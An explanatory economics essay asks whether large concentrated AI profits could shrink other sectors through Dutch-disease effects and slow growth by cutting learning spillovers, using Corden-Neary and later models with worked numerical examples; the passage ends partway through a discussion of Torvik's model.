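# AI windfalls, learning and research: would large concentrated gains from AI slow growth in the rest of the economy?

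## What an AI windfall is and how it could slow growth

An AI windfall is a gain from artificial intelligence far larger than the reward needed to get the work done. Such gains may go to a handful of companies, or to the few countries where those companies and their suppliers are based. This is most likely if AI turns out to be transformative, meaning that it changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Most debate about windfalls concerns fairness, but economists who study oil, gas and foreign aid also worry about growth. A very profitable industry can make other industries shrink, and people in those industries may have been learning things that the whole economy relied on.

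It seems odd at first that the country, or the world as a whole, could end up knowing less than it otherwise would have. No existing knowledge was destroyed and no universities closed. Workers took better-paid jobs, consumers bought cheaper imports, and the country earned more than before.

### The Dutch gas field

The idea goes back to the Netherlands, where drillers found a very large natural gas field at Slochteren, Groningen, in 1959. (Some accounts, including *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers, 2026), put the gas in the North Sea, but the Groningen field is on land.) Gas exports soared, foreign money flowed in, and the guilder grew stronger. A Dutch machine maker with costs in guilders now had to charge German customers more or earn less on each sale. In 1977 *The Economist* coined the term "Dutch disease" for this pattern, in which a boom in one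 sector shrinks other traded sectors. According to the magazine's later summary, quoted by Econlib, unemployment rose from 1.1% to 5.1% between 1970 and 1977 while corporate investment tumbled. Gas extraction created few jobs, and the Dutch tried to hold the guilder down with low interest rates, which drove investment out of the country.

The Dutch case is weak evidence that windfalls slow growth. The Econlib article objects that unemployment soared throughout Western Europe in those years, and that the Netherlands is now among the world's largest exporters. *The Dutch Disease* (Gylfason, 2006) reports that Dutch exports fell markedly relative to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) during the 1960s, but adds that the problem "proved short-lived". *The 'Dutch Disease'* (van Wijnbergen, 1984), however, describes manufacturing as still in decline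 in both the Netherlands and Britain, and blames pressure on real wages. The Netherlands seems to have had a mild case of Dutch disease, if it had one at all, so the argument has to rest on models and evidence from other countries.

People often confuse Dutch disease with the resource curse, a wider and more disputed claim that resource wealth lowers a country's growth or worsens its government. Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers trace the term "resource curse" to a 1993 book and think the curse may be less pervasive than economists once believed. They point to newer studies that find higher employment, better living standards and lower child mortality around mines. But most of those studies look at households near a mine, so they provide little evidence about whether a country's other industries keep learning, which is the question here.

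### Four gains that go by the same name

A kiosk owner gets a small windfall when the city builds a metro station on her corner and her sales triple. She would have kept the kiosk open anyway, so economists call the surplus a rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. With AI, the word "windfall" covers at least four different gains, and an invented example shows how they differ.

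Suppose firms used to pay $100 for a piece of bookkeeping that an AI system can do for $10. If the system's maker has no competitors and charges $90, it keeps $80 as monopoly profit and the customer saves $10. If the customer is in another country, the $90 is also export income for the maker's country. If investors expect many years of such sales, the maker's share price jumps before most of the money arrives. If rivals push the price down to $12, customers get $88 of the $90 saving through lower prices.

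These gains affect the rest of the economy in different ways. Monopoly profit from customers at home mostly changes who has money to spend. Export income, the kind of gain the Dutch had, brings in foreign purchasing power, so the country can import more goods without exporting more of its other products, and can make fewer goods itself.

A rise in share prices adds to shareholders' wealth but is not income. Shareholders may spend more because they feel richer, and the firm can raise money cheaply, but the gain can vanish. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*, a news report on the October 2026 outlook of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), mentions a warning scenario in which American shares drop by 20%. A price cut is a real and fairly safe gain, spread over everyone who buys the service. It is a productivity gain but not a windfall, because no single party receives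 more than a small share. An invention that earns monopoly profit at first can lead to lower prices within a few years if competitors catch up, so a forecast of how much AI will add to output does not show how large the windfall will be.

### Traded goods, learning and growth

The rest of the vocabulary is simple enough, though some of the terms have misleading names.

Traded sectors sell at world prices and compete with imports, while non-traded sectors sell only at home. T-shirts are traded, but haircuts are non-traded because hardly anyone travels abroad for one. The real exchange rate is the price of non-traded goods relative to traded goods. If a haircut costs €20 and a T-shirt €10, one haircut is worth two T-shirts. If a windfall then makes people richer, they want more of both. The extra T-shirts come from abroad at the same €10, but the extra haircuts have to come from local barbers,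 whose price rises to, say, €30, or three T-shirts. Barbershops can now pay higher wages, and the local T-shirt factory loses competitiveness because it has to match those wages while still selling at €10. This can happen even inside the euro area, without a national currency that strengthens on the foreign exchange market as the guilder did.

Learning by doing is productivity growth that comes from producing, without any separate research. For example, someone assembling two identical flat-pack wardrobes might take half as long on the second. In the factories that built B-17 bombers during the Second World War, the cost per plane fell as more were built.

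A spillover is knowledge that benefits firms that did not pay for it. Suppose a baker works out how to keep sourdough fresh for a week. Her apprentice leaves to open his own shop, and soon the whole town has better bread, though only she paid for the failed loaves. A knowledge-producing sector is an activity whose knowledge raises productivity elsewhere in this way. The knowledge can be a by-product, as in her bakery, or the purpose, as in a university.

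The last distinction is between a level effect, which makes income permanently lower by a fixed percentage, and a growth effect, which makes the gap widen every year. Suppose three colleagues start on the same salary. The first gets a 2% raise every year. The second takes a single 5% pay cut and then gets the same raises, so after fifty years he is still 5% behind the first. The third takes no cut but gets raises of 1.5%, so she is about 5% behind the first after ten years and about 22% behind after fifty. Models of resource booms can produce either effect. In some of the models surveyed in *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011), growth falls only temporarily, which leaves income lower but growing at its old pace. In others, where capital moves freely across borders and learning happens only in the traded sector, the boom permanently lowers the growth rate.

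### The argument in five steps

With these terms the worry about AI becomes an argument that one can test piece by piece:

1. A few firms or countries earn very large gains from AI.
2. Other sectors shrink. This happens either because the recipients spend their gains on non-traded goods, which pulls workers and capital that way (the spending effect), or because the AI sector itself hires workers and draws in capital and electricity (the resource-movement effect).
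3. The sectors that shrink produce knowledge which others use without paying for it.
4. Nothing replaces that knowledge, AI included.
5. So long-run income is lower than it could be.

It is not harmful in itself for other sectors to shrink. Van der Ploeg calls a declining traded sector "the appropriate market response" to a windfall, since a country that can buy T-shirts with its gas revenue has little reason to make them. Max Corden and Peter Neary's 1982 model is the standard account of how a boom squeezes other industries. According to *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, they treated the boom as a gain in welfare, and later authors introduced the idea that it was harmful. The same article objects that their model stops when the boom ends. If so, it could not have shown lasting damage even if there was some.

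The harm comes from spillovers, the part of a factory's learning that benefits other firms. If everything the workers learn stays inside the factory, the owner has good reason to borrow through the unprofitable years to preserve their skills, and if she closes anyway, the skills were probably not worth the cost. But if half of what they learn benefits other firms, she ignores that half when deciding, and closes a factory that was worth keeping open for the country as a whole.

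The second step also requires separating crowding out from displacement by automation. Crowding out means that an activity shrinks because its inputs become more expensive or its buyers turn elsewhere. A translation agency may close, for example, because its translators have left for better-paid work financed by AI money, or because rents in its city have doubled. Displacement by automation would instead close the agency because software now translates well enough, and this would happen even if the software were free and earned nobody any money. Only crowding out by AI money or AI demand belongs to the argument about windfalls. Taxing or redistributing AI firms' profits would not address displacement by automation, since the software would translate just as well.

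The argument also changes when applied to the world instead of one country. If Dutch factories lose orders, German factories may win them and Germans will do the learning instead, so the world may lose nothing even though the Netherlands does. The world also has no export income, because it has nobody to sell to. For the world to know less, the windfall has to move people and money out of knowledge-producing work everywhere at once, for instance from laboratories into building sites or luxury services. That is possible, but the Dutch case is not evidence for it.

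The fourth premise faced little challenge in the debate about oil, because gas fields don't produce new knowledge. AI systems may, and if they produce useful knowledge faster than the shrinking sectors would have, the argument fails at this premise, even if the other steps hold.

The argument also requires all four premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, and the chances were independent (they probably are not), the chance that all four are true would be 24%. So a reader can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

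### Lower than what?

The conclusion that income will be "lower" is incomplete until one adds a comparison, and writers on windfalls often slide between two.

Income with AI can be compared with income in a world that has no AI, or in a world that has the same AI and the same gains but uses those gains better. Suppose that thirty years from now income would stand at 100 without AI. With AI, it would stand at 150 if the recipients spend their gains in a way that deprives other sectors of learning, and at 160 if they spend them in a way that does not. In the first case, AI has made people 50% richer, but the poor use of its gains has left them about 6% poorer than they could have been.

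If the comparison is with a better use of the same AI, any loss of knowledge that isn't offset is enough to show harm. It takes far more to show harm relative to a world without AI, because the lost learning would have to outweigh everything that AI contributes. A level effect would have to be enormous to do that. A growth effect could be small, but it would need time. For example, if AI raised income by 50% once and for all, and the lost learning cut yearly growth from 2% to 1.5%, people would still be better off with AI for about eighty years.

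The fifth step of the argument is that the gains from AI could be put to better use. This is compatible with Corden and Neary's view that a boom raises welfare, because they compared an economy that has a boom with one that has none. The resource curse, in contrast, usually means that a country would have grown faster if it had never found oil. Evidence against the curse therefore doesn't refute the better-use claim, and evidence for the better-use claim doesn't show that anyone would be better off without AI. The better-use claim is also more useful for policy, because governments and firms have some say over how the gains are spent and may have much less over whether AI arrives.

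### How large the gains are so far

The first premise is the easiest to check against figures, at least in part. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the source of the usual yardstick, proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Its indicative threshold is yearly profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) puts world output at market exchange rates at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. One percent of the 2026 projection is about $1.26 trillion.

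No AI company is close to that threshold on its latest accounts, but NVIDIA is no longer absurdly far from it. The company, which designs the chips that run much of today's AI, reported operating income of $77.5 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that rate, it would make $310 billion a year before tax and $261 billion after tax, or about 0.25% and 0.21% of GWP. Operating income is closer to the pre-tax definition used by O'Keefe and colleagues. On that measure, NVIDIA's share of GWP has roughly doubled from 0.12% a year earlier. Its profit would have to roughly quadruple to reach the 1% threshold, which is a lot to expect of a company this size.

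This is a rough test. NVIDIA's profit is easy to attribute to AI because data centers bring in 93% of its revenue. Most other large technology companies report their AI earnings together with those from advertising, software or retail, so nobody can add up the AI sector's profits from published accounts. NVIDIA's profit also comes largely from other companies' investment. Its customers buy chips in the hope of earning money from AI later, and Mint reports the IMF's warning that they are investing before any widespread improvement in productivity has appeared. If AI earns them less than they hope, they will order fewer chips and NVIDIA's profit will fall.

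The accounts also can't show how much of the profit is a windfall in the strict sense. Operating income was about $67 of every $100 in sales, which looks like a lot of rent, but some of it is a reward for research done and risks taken in earlier years.

It is unclear whether profits will concentrate further. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues gave several reasons to expect it: a few firms have exceptional access to talent, data and computing power; serving one more customer costs little, which favors firms that are already large; and a system that can apply what it learns in one field to another rewards firms that work in many fields. They also gave reasons for doubt. If such transfer proves difficult, each industry may get its own monopoly instead of one firm dominating them all, and if systems come to need less data, owning a lot of it becomes less of an advantage. They considered a windfall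 on the scale they described unlikely but not implausible. The profits of one chip supplier in 2026 are a reason to take the possibility more seriously than they did.

The concentration is already clear among countries. Exports from Taiwan and South Korea make up almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to IMF figures in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. Mint reports that the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% this year and South Korea's by 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the world. Only part of the export revenue is profit, since much of it pays for materials and machines. The two growth rates also suggest that the same boom can add a lot to one economy's growth and only a little to another's.

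For the first premise, this means that 1% of GWP is the wrong threshold for judging whether Dutch disease can begin. That threshold is for deciding when a firm should start giving money away. Wages and the price of haircuts in Taiwan respond to how large the gain is relative to Taiwan's economy and how much of it people spend there. NVIDIA paid $28.1 billion of its $65.3 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks. Those shareholders live in many countries, and some will have reinvested the money in other shares.

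## How a boom in one sector makes other sectors shrink

*Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) divides a country's economy into three sectors, labelled energy, manufacturing and services. Energy and manufactured goods are traded internationally at world prices, which the country is too small to influence. Services are not traded internationally, so their price adjusts until local supply matches local demand. The boom begins when better technology makes the energy sector more productive. The model can also describe a boom in other products, such as chips or AI services. Corden and Neary also had in mind countries such as Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, where advanced industries were displacing older ones.

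In the simplest version of the model, workers can change sectors but equipment cannot. Each sector has its own stock of equipment, such as drilling platforms, lathes or hotel buildings, which economists call a fixed factor. Because the stock is fixed, the tenth worker in a workshop with five lathes adds less output than the fifth. Firms hire until one more worker would bring in no more than their wage. Workers leave any sector that pays less, so wages are the same everywhere. Wages also adjust freely, so nobody is out of work. The country spends exactly what it earns, and the model includes only relative prices, not money.

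Corden and Neary trace the consequences of the boom in two stages. In the first, the price of services has not yet changed. Each energy worker now produces more, so energy firms can offer higher wages, and they hire people away from both manufacturing and services. This is the resource-movement effect. It is negligible if the booming sector employs few people, as Corden and Neary thought British oil did.

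People then spend some of their extra income on services. This raises the price of services, which are already in shorter supply because the sector has just lost workers to the energy sector. Service firms raise wages, and manufacturing loses workers for a second time. Services may end up larger or smaller than before, depending on whether they gain more from the extra spending than they lose to the energy sector, but manufacturing shrinks in both cases.

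A country's real exchange rate therefore rises as part of its adjustment to the boom. Corden and Neary regard the rise as a symptom of this adjustment, although commentators sometimes blame it for the decline of manufacturing.

### An economy of 100 workers

In an invented example, a country has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a year of whatever they work on and earn a wage of 1. People spend 60% of their income on non-traded goods, such as haircuts, and 40% on traded goods, such as T-shirts. Without a windfall, total income is 100, so 60 people cut hair and 40 make T-shirts.

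Now the country receives a windfall of 20 from abroad each year and spends all of it. Income rises to 120. People spend 60% of that, or 72, on haircuts, so 72 people cut hair and 28 make T-shirts. People buy 48 T-shirts (40% of 120). The country makes 28 of them and uses the windfall to import the other 20.

In the third case, the booming sector also needs 10 workers. It pays them the usual wage of 1 each and has a windfall of 20 left over. Income is still 120, so demand for haircuts is still 72, which leaves only 18 workers to make T-shirts. The country still consumes 48 T-shirts, so it imports 30. The booming sector now earns enough abroad to pay for these imports, 20 in windfall and 10 to cover wages.

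| | No windfall | Windfall of 20 | Windfall of 20, boom hires 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Workers in non-traded production | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Workers in the booming sector | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Workers in other traded production | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Traded goods the boom pays for | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Traded goods consumed | 40 | 48 | 48 |

In this economy, traded production employs 40 workers, minus 0.6 for each unit of windfall that people spend and minus one for each worker the boom hires. Here the spending effect removes 12 traded jobs and the resource-movement effect removes 10. A boom can therefore shrink other industries considerably even if it hires nobody.

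### Why prices sometimes move and sometimes don't

The real exchange rate is the same in all of these cases. A haircut always costs one T-shirt, because a worker who leaves the T-shirt factory to become a barber makes one fewer T-shirt and gives one more haircut, however many barbers there already are. So traded production can fall by more than half without a real appreciation, the usual warning sign of Dutch disease.

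This changes once a sector has a fixed factor. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Fiscal Policy and Dutch Disease*, reduces a boom that needs no workers to two conditions. In his version the split of spending can vary with prices. With the split fixed at 60 to 40, as in the example, the conditions are:

P × G = 1.5 × (F + W)

P × G′ = F′

P is the real exchange rate, G is the output of non-traded goods, F is home output of traded goods and W is the windfall. G′ and F′ are the output one more worker would add in each sector. The first condition holds because people spend one and a half times as much on non-traded goods as on traded ones. The second makes a worker's pay the same in both sectors.

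In the 100-worker economy, G′ and F′ are always 1, so P has to be 1 as well. But if barbers share a fixed number of chairs, each new barber adds less than the one before, so G′ falls and P has to rise. If T-shirt makers share a fixed number of sewing machines, each one who leaves gives the rest more machine time, so F′ rises and P also has to rise.

In an extreme case, the country has only 60 barber chairs, and each chair serves one barber. When the windfall of 20 T-shirts arrives, no factory worker can switch to cutting hair, so the factory still makes 40 T-shirts and the country consumes 60. People then want to spend 90 on the 60 available haircuts, which raises the price to 1.5. Barbers still earn 1, because any factory worker would take the job at that wage, and the owners of the chairs keep the other 0.5. With 66 chairs, six workers can move and the price is about 1.23. With 72 chairs,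 the price is back to 1 and the factory has 28 workers left. As capacity for haircuts grows, the windfall raises their price less and moves more workers out of the factory.

In his survey, van der Ploeg shows that the price rise is larger when non-traded goods make up more of people's spending and when buyers are reluctant to switch to traded goods. It is smaller if higher wages bring more people into work, including migrants. But migrants also add to the demand for non-traded services. To keep 40 people making T-shirts in the 100-worker economy, the country would need to admit 30 migrants rather than 12, because migrants who spend like everyone else create demand for 18 more barbers.

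### When a boom helps manufacturing

Over a longer period, equipment can also move between sectors, or at least new investment can go elsewhere, and some of the results can reverse. Suppose a factory worker needs two machines and a service worker needs one, and the country has 100 workers and 140 machines. All of them are in use when 40 people work in factories and 60 in services. Now the booming sector hires 10 workers but takes no machines. At unchanged prices and methods, the only way to employ the remaining 90 workers and all 140 machines is to have 50 people in factories and 40 in services. Manufacturing grows because the boom took only workers, and services need more workers per machine than factories do.

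Corden and Neary call this outcome pro-industrialisation. The price of services would rise and reverse some of the shift, but on their assumptions manufacturing still ends up larger before people spend their new income. The spending effect tends to shrink manufacturing, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger. In a third version of the model, capital moves freely among all three sectors. Manufacturing is then certain to shrink only if the number of machines it uses per worker is between those of the other two sectors.

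For AI the opposite case may matter more, since data centers use a lot of equipment and few people. If a boom takes 10 machines and no workers from the same economy, factory employment falls from 40 to 30 and services grow from 60 to 70. The price of services may even fall as their supply grows. Van der Ploeg credits this possibility to a 1982 paper by Neary and Douglas Purvis. The effect occurs only if the boom uses capital that factories would otherwise have used. A country that can borrow and import as much equipment as it likes at an unchanged price can supply both data centers and factories.

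### What fades and what lasts

A country can easily provide more haircuts, because barbers are easy to train and chairs are cheap, but to provide more hospital care it needs buildings, nurses and people to teach the nurses. Van der Ploeg and Venables (2010) model this problem in *Absorbing a windfall of foreign exchange*. They note that it takes teachers to produce teachers, and they call such capital "home-grown". In their model, producing new capital requires non-traded inputs, which the windfall has made scarce.

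One of their simulations resembles the 100-worker economy. The windfall brings in 20.8% of initial GDP a year, non-traded goods are 60% of consumption, and only non-traded production uses capital. When news of the windfall arrives, the price of non-traded goods jumps by about 16%. The high price attracts investment to that sector, and as new capacity comes into use, the price gradually returns to its starting level. People consume about 16% more at first and 25% more in the end, because they put off some purchases until the price has come down.

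If traded production uses capital too, wages also jump, since firms that want to expand have to attract workers from the factories. Investment in the traded sector stops for some years while old machines wear out, and resumes once the sector has reached a smaller size. Wages later dip below their old level before returning to it.

So the rise in prices and wages fades, but for as long as the windfall lasts, traded production has less capital and fewer workers than before, and non-traded production has more of both. A country's real exchange rate can therefore return to normal even though its manufacturing has shrunk, so the rate alone does not show whether manufacturing has recovered.

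An economy adjusts faster when it can import more of its new capital. When van der Ploeg and Venables cut the non-traded share of investment goods in their model from 75% to 30%, the economy took about half as long to settle, though prices jumped higher at first because firms rushed to invest. Some Gulf states have also brought in skilled workers and whole construction crews from abroad. Van der Ploeg writes that the symptoms of Dutch disease disappear if a country can import all the capital or labor it needs. With imported capital, the price spike does disappear, but the reallocation still happens, and all at once. In the 100-worker economy, importing barber chairs would leave the factory with 28 workers immediately.

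### Five channels from AI to other industries

Spending by shareholders is the closest match to the windfall of 20, and it has this effect when the profit comes from abroad and the owners spend it at home. Corden and Neary note that if foreign investors financed the boom, the profits they take out of the country weaken the spending effect. If foreigners owned three-quarters of the AI firms in the 100-worker economy, only 5 of the 20 would stay, and traded production would keep 37 workers instead of 28. Taxes matter in a similar way because they let the government decide how to spend part of the windfall. The effect also depends on what shareholders buy. Van der Ploeg mentions that the real exchange rate can fall if income shifts towards people who spend little of it on non-traded goods.

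Spending can also rise before the profits arrive. In van der Ploeg and Venables's model, households can borrow freely, so they respond when they learn of a windfall, and its exact timing does not matter. Rising share prices could also lead households to spend early. If the profits never arrive, workers will have moved and businesses will have built premises to serve customers who can no longer pay.

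Engineers' pay is part of the resource-movement effect, but workers in other jobs, such as barbers, can't easily replace engineers. Suppose that 10 of the 100 workers can write software and AI firms hire 5 of them. That is only 5% of the workforce, but it leaves half as many programmers for other employers, such as a company that makes medical scanners. The average wage may hardly change while the scanner maker's costs rise a lot. Corden and Neary account for this possibility by allowing some kinds of skilled labor to count as a fixed factor in the short run.

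Corden and Neary show that a boom can also release workers to other sectors, if new technology saves so much labor that the booming sector needs fewer workers at the old wage. AI firms that hand much of their programming to their own systems might at some point do the same. The AI sector's hiring would then be a better guide than its sales to whether it is drawing workers away from the rest of the economy.

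Electricity is like the barber chairs because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. When data centers add to demand, the price rises until other users cut back, and it can come down again once there is new capacity. Van der Ploeg and Venables list electric power among the public services whose shortage can delay an economy's adjustment. Electricity is also an input to other firms' production. Corden and Neary compare a more expensive input to a step backwards in technology, since its users get less for the same money. If power makes up 40% of an aluminum smelter's costs and its price rises by a quarter, the smelter's total costs rise by 10%. It cannot charge more for the metal, because smelters on other grids have not had the same increase.

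Chips are traded worldwide, so a shortage raises their price everywhere. In a country that exports chips, a higher price has much the same effect as better technology, because chip makers hire more and people have more to spend. A country that imports chips becomes poorer and has less to spend on services, so the spending effect is reversed. Carmakers in both countries pay more for chips, but so do their foreign rivals. Expensive chips therefore hurt the industries that use them in every country, whereas expensive electricity puts one region's industries at a disadvantage.

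The fifth channel is the cost of borrowing, which is almost absent from the models so far. Van der Ploeg and Venables assume that a country can borrow as much as it wants at a world interest rate it does not affect. This is reasonable for a small country but not for the United States.

### Interest rates in a large economy

*Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* objects that the 1982 model seems to leave out large economies without giving a clear reason. A small country, unlike a large one, can meet extra demand from outside. It borrows abroad, imports machines and T-shirts, and has to produce only non-traded goods, such as haircuts and buildings, at home. As the prices of those goods rise, workers move out of factories to produce them.

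The world as a whole cannot borrow from anyone else. Suppose it earns 100 a year, of which it saves and invests 25, and AI firms now want to invest 5 more in data centers. Somebody has to consume or invest less. As AI firms compete for loans, the interest rate goes up. If people save 2 more because of the higher rate, other investment still has to fall by 3, from 25 to 22.

Higher interest rates stop projects that were only just worth doing. A factory that costs 100 and earns 6 a year is worth building when loans cost 5% but not when they cost 7%. If the rate rises to 7%, the owner cancels the factory, and the builders and electricians who would have worked on it can work on a data center instead. A higher price of services would shift workers in much the same way in a small country. In practice, the central bank may raise the rate itself if it sees demand exceeding what the economy can produce.

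A very large country falls between these two cases. It can borrow abroad, but doing so raises the interest rate it pays. The higher rate also attracts foreign money, which strengthens the currency, so its exporters may face both more expensive loans and a stronger currency.

A higher real exchange rate hurts exporters and firms that compete with imports, while higher interest rates hurt anyone who builds things that pay off slowly, whether or not the product is traded. Homebuilding is non-traded, so it should gain from a Dutch-disease boom, but it suffers when interest rates rise. Higher rates barely affect a consulting firm that exports advice and owns little more than laptops. In a large economy, looking for damage only among exporters could therefore miss some of it.

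The effect on other borrowers could also reverse from one decade to the next. While AI firms are building, they borrow money or spend profits they could have lent to others, which pushes interest rates up. If they later earn large profits and their shareholders save most of them, more money will be available to lend and rates should fall.

### Why a smaller sector is not yet a loss

In the 100-worker economy, traded production loses 12 or 22 of its 40 workers, and the country ends up with 20% more haircuts and 20% more T-shirts. Moving a barber back to the factory would add one T-shirt and remove one haircut, and people value the two equally, so a government has nothing to correct. Corden and Neary rule out losses for the country as a whole by assuming that markets work without distortions, and van der Ploeg and Venables reach the same conclusion about slow adjustment. In their model, even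 the price jump is efficient, because it leads people to wait until the country can supply what they want.

Some people do lose. Higher wages make factory owners' equipment worth less. In Corden and Neary's simplest model, workers can buy more T-shirts with their wages but perhaps fewer haircuts, so those who spend most of their pay on local services may be worse off. These losses raise questions of fairness, though the gains are large enough to compensate the losers, whether or not anyone does so.

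Other sectors do not have to shrink permanently. In van der Ploeg's simulation of a 22-period windfall, manufacturing capital and employment decline during the windfall and gradually return to their old levels afterwards. This version of his model does not include learning by doing.

A country loses from the shift only if the prices that guide firms and workers leave something out. One possibility is that wages cannot fall, so workers who leave one sector may not find jobs in another. The argument about AI relies instead on spillovers from traded production. Suppose each T-shirt maker also produced knowledge worth 0.1 a year to other firms. If 12 of them became barbers, the country would lose 1.2 a year, which is small next to a windfall of 20 unless the losses build up from year to year.

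## When a shrinking sector means less learning and lower growth

Lost learning builds up from year to year. A factory that finds a faster way to sew a seam this year can build on that method next year, so a year of missed learning makes every later year a little poorer. Economists began to include this effect in models of resource booms in the 1980s, and Matsen and Torvik describe such models as the most widespread theoretical explanation of why resource-rich countries have grown slowly. The models differ on how much damage a windfall does, mostly because of their assumptions about who learns and who benefits.

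### Growth in the 100-worker economy

Suppose people in the 100-worker economy learn by making traded goods, so productivity rises each year by 0.05 times the share of workers who make them. Suppose also that productivity rises as much for barbers as for T-shirt makers, perhaps because factories train managers and mechanics who later work elsewhere. With 40 workers in the factory, productivity grows by 2.0% a year. A windfall worth 20% of labor income moves 12 of them into barbershops, leaving 28. As long as the windfall stays at 20% of labor income, productivity grows by only 1.4% a year.

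The country starts out 20% richer than it would have been without the windfall, then loses about 0.6% a year relative to that path. The gain is gone after about 30 years, and after 60 years the country is 16% poorer than it would have been, although it still receives the windfall every year.

Whether the windfall was worth having depends on how much people care about income decades away. Each year of the windfall brings in a fifth of a year's labor income and lowers all later income by 0.6%. If people discount future income at 5% a year while it grows at 2%, all the country's future income is worth about 33 years of current income, and 0.6% of that is a fifth of a year's income. So at a 5% discount rate, the loss cancels the gain. At a higher rate the windfall leaves people better off, and at a lower rate it leaves them worse off. But nobody would turn down a personal share to avoid the slower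 growth, because that growth loss falls on everyone.

These numbers are for a windfall that grows as fast as wages. If the windfall stayed at 20 a year while wages rose, it would matter less and less. Workers would gradually return to the factory and growth would recover to 2.0%, but productivity would end up 30% lower than it would have been without the windfall. The windfall would then have a very large effect on the level of productivity but no lasting effect on its growth rate.

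### Temporary booms and permanent losses

Van Wijnbergen built an early model of this kind in *The Dutch Disease*. It has two periods, and the traded sector's productivity in the second depends on its output in the first. He was writing about countries with high but temporary oil revenues, which he thought might be "somewhat of a mixed blessing".

When a ten-year windfall in the 100-worker economy ends, the 12 barbers go back to making T-shirts and growth returns to 2.0%. But the ten years of slower learning leave productivity permanently about 6% lower than it would have been without the windfall. Employment figures would not show this loss, since the factory has its 40 workers again.

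In *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease*, Krugman (1987) models countries that compete industry by industry, with productivity in each industry depending on experience. In this kind of model, an industry that leaves during a boom may never return. Suppose Dutch firms can make bicycles 10% more cheaply than Danish firms because they have made more of them. A gas boom raises Dutch wages by 20%, and the orders go to Denmark. Danish firms then gain 2% a year on the Dutch, who have stopped making bicycles. If the boom ends after three years and wages return to their old level, Dutch firms are still about 4% cheaper and win the orders back. If it ends after ten years, Danish firms are about 10% cheaper and keep the orders. To win them back, the Dutch would have to accept lower wages than before the boom.

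The 100-worker economy loses about the same amount of learning with each extra year of windfall. In the bicycle example, the Dutch lose nothing permanently in the first five years, but they lose the industry in the sixth. If AI windfalls work like the bicycle example, a short boom could be harmless even if a longer one of the same size were not.

Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, points out that Van Wijnbergen and Krugman both assume that what traded firms learn stays in the traded sector. The rule in the 100-worker economy, that barbers benefit fully from what the factory learns, comes from a 1995 model by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner. If barbers learned nothing from the factory, they would lose nothing when it shrank. Only T-shirts would become more expensive than without the windfall, and people spend 40% of their income on those. The windfall would then slow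 growth in living standards by 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.6, and the initial 20% gain would last about 76 years instead of 30.

### One country or the whole world

Matsuyama (1991), in *Agricultural Productivity, Comparative Advantage and Economic Growth*, studied an economy with farms and factories that receives no windfall from abroad. Only the factories generate learning, and as people get richer, their spending on food rises more slowly than their income. He found that the effect of more productive farms on growth depends on whether the country trades.

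In a hypothetical country of 100 people that does not trade, each person eats one sack of grain and each farmer grows two. The country needs 50 farmers, so 50 people can work in factories. If a better plow lets each farmer grow four sacks, 25 farmers are enough and 75 people can work in factories. Under the same learning rule as before, growth rises from 2.5% to 3.75% a year. This example illustrates the traditional view that an agricultural revolution has to come before an industrial one.

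If the country can sell grain abroad at a fixed world price, the same plow doubles what a farmer earns. People leave the factories for the farms until the land is so crowded that one more farmer would earn no more than a factory worker. The country exports grain, imports manufactured goods and learns less. Farming has the same effect here as gas had in the Dutch case, even though farmers work for their income rather than receiving a windfall.

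Later models make the result for trading countries less certain. Chang, Chen and Hsu, in *Agricultural Productivity and Economic Growth*, add the taxes that a productive farm sector pays, which a government can spend on infrastructure. Chu, Furukawa and colleagues (2024), in *Agricultural Trade and Industrial Development*, model two countries that trade farm goods and find that better farming in one country can make its industry take off earlier or later.

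The world is a closed economy, so the case without trade is the one relevant to whether AI could slow growth everywhere. Even in that case, the favorable result depends on what people buy. Better farming tools free workers for other jobs because people soon have enough food. If people always spent the same share of their income on food, the better plow would move nobody out of farming, because they would eat twice as much.

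Adding a second 100-worker country to the example shows what happens to learning worldwide when one country earns a windfall from another. Suppose the second country also used to have 60 barbers and 40 T-shirt makers, and the first country earns its 20 by selling AI services to the second. After paying for those services, people in the second country have 80 left, and they spend 48 on haircuts and 32 on T-shirts. The second country then has 48 barbers and 52 T-shirt makers, 20 of whom make the T-shirts that go to the first country as payment.

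The first country has lost 12 T-shirt makers and the second has gained 12, so together they still have 80. If each country learns only from its own factories, growth falls to 1.4% in the first and rises to 2.6% in the second. If factory knowledge crosses borders freely, both keep growing at 2.0%. Dutch disease may therefore slow growth in the country with the windfall without slowing it in the world as a whole.

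This depends on two assumptions. One is that a factory worker adds as much to productivity through learning in either country. If a worker in the second country added only half as much, the world would lose half of the learning that moved. The other is that the owners of AI firms spend money the same way as the firms' customers. If the owners spent 80% of the 20 on haircuts and other services instead of 60%, another four factory workers would become barbers, and average growth in the two countries would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%. This loss is much smaller than the 0.6 points that the first country loses on its own.

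### When barbers learn too

None of these models lets barbers generate any learning. Torvik's model does, and part of what each sector learns also reaches the other. If N and T are the shares of workers in non-traded and traded production, productivity grows as follows:

Growth of non-traded productivity = u × N + a × v × T

Growth of traded productivity = v × T + b × u × N

The parameters u and v measure how much workers add to productivity in their own sector. A fraction a of the factory's learning reaches the barbers, and a fraction b of the barbers' learning reaches the factory. Van Wijnbergen and Krugman in effect set u, a and b to zero. Sachs and Warner set u and b to zero and a to 1.

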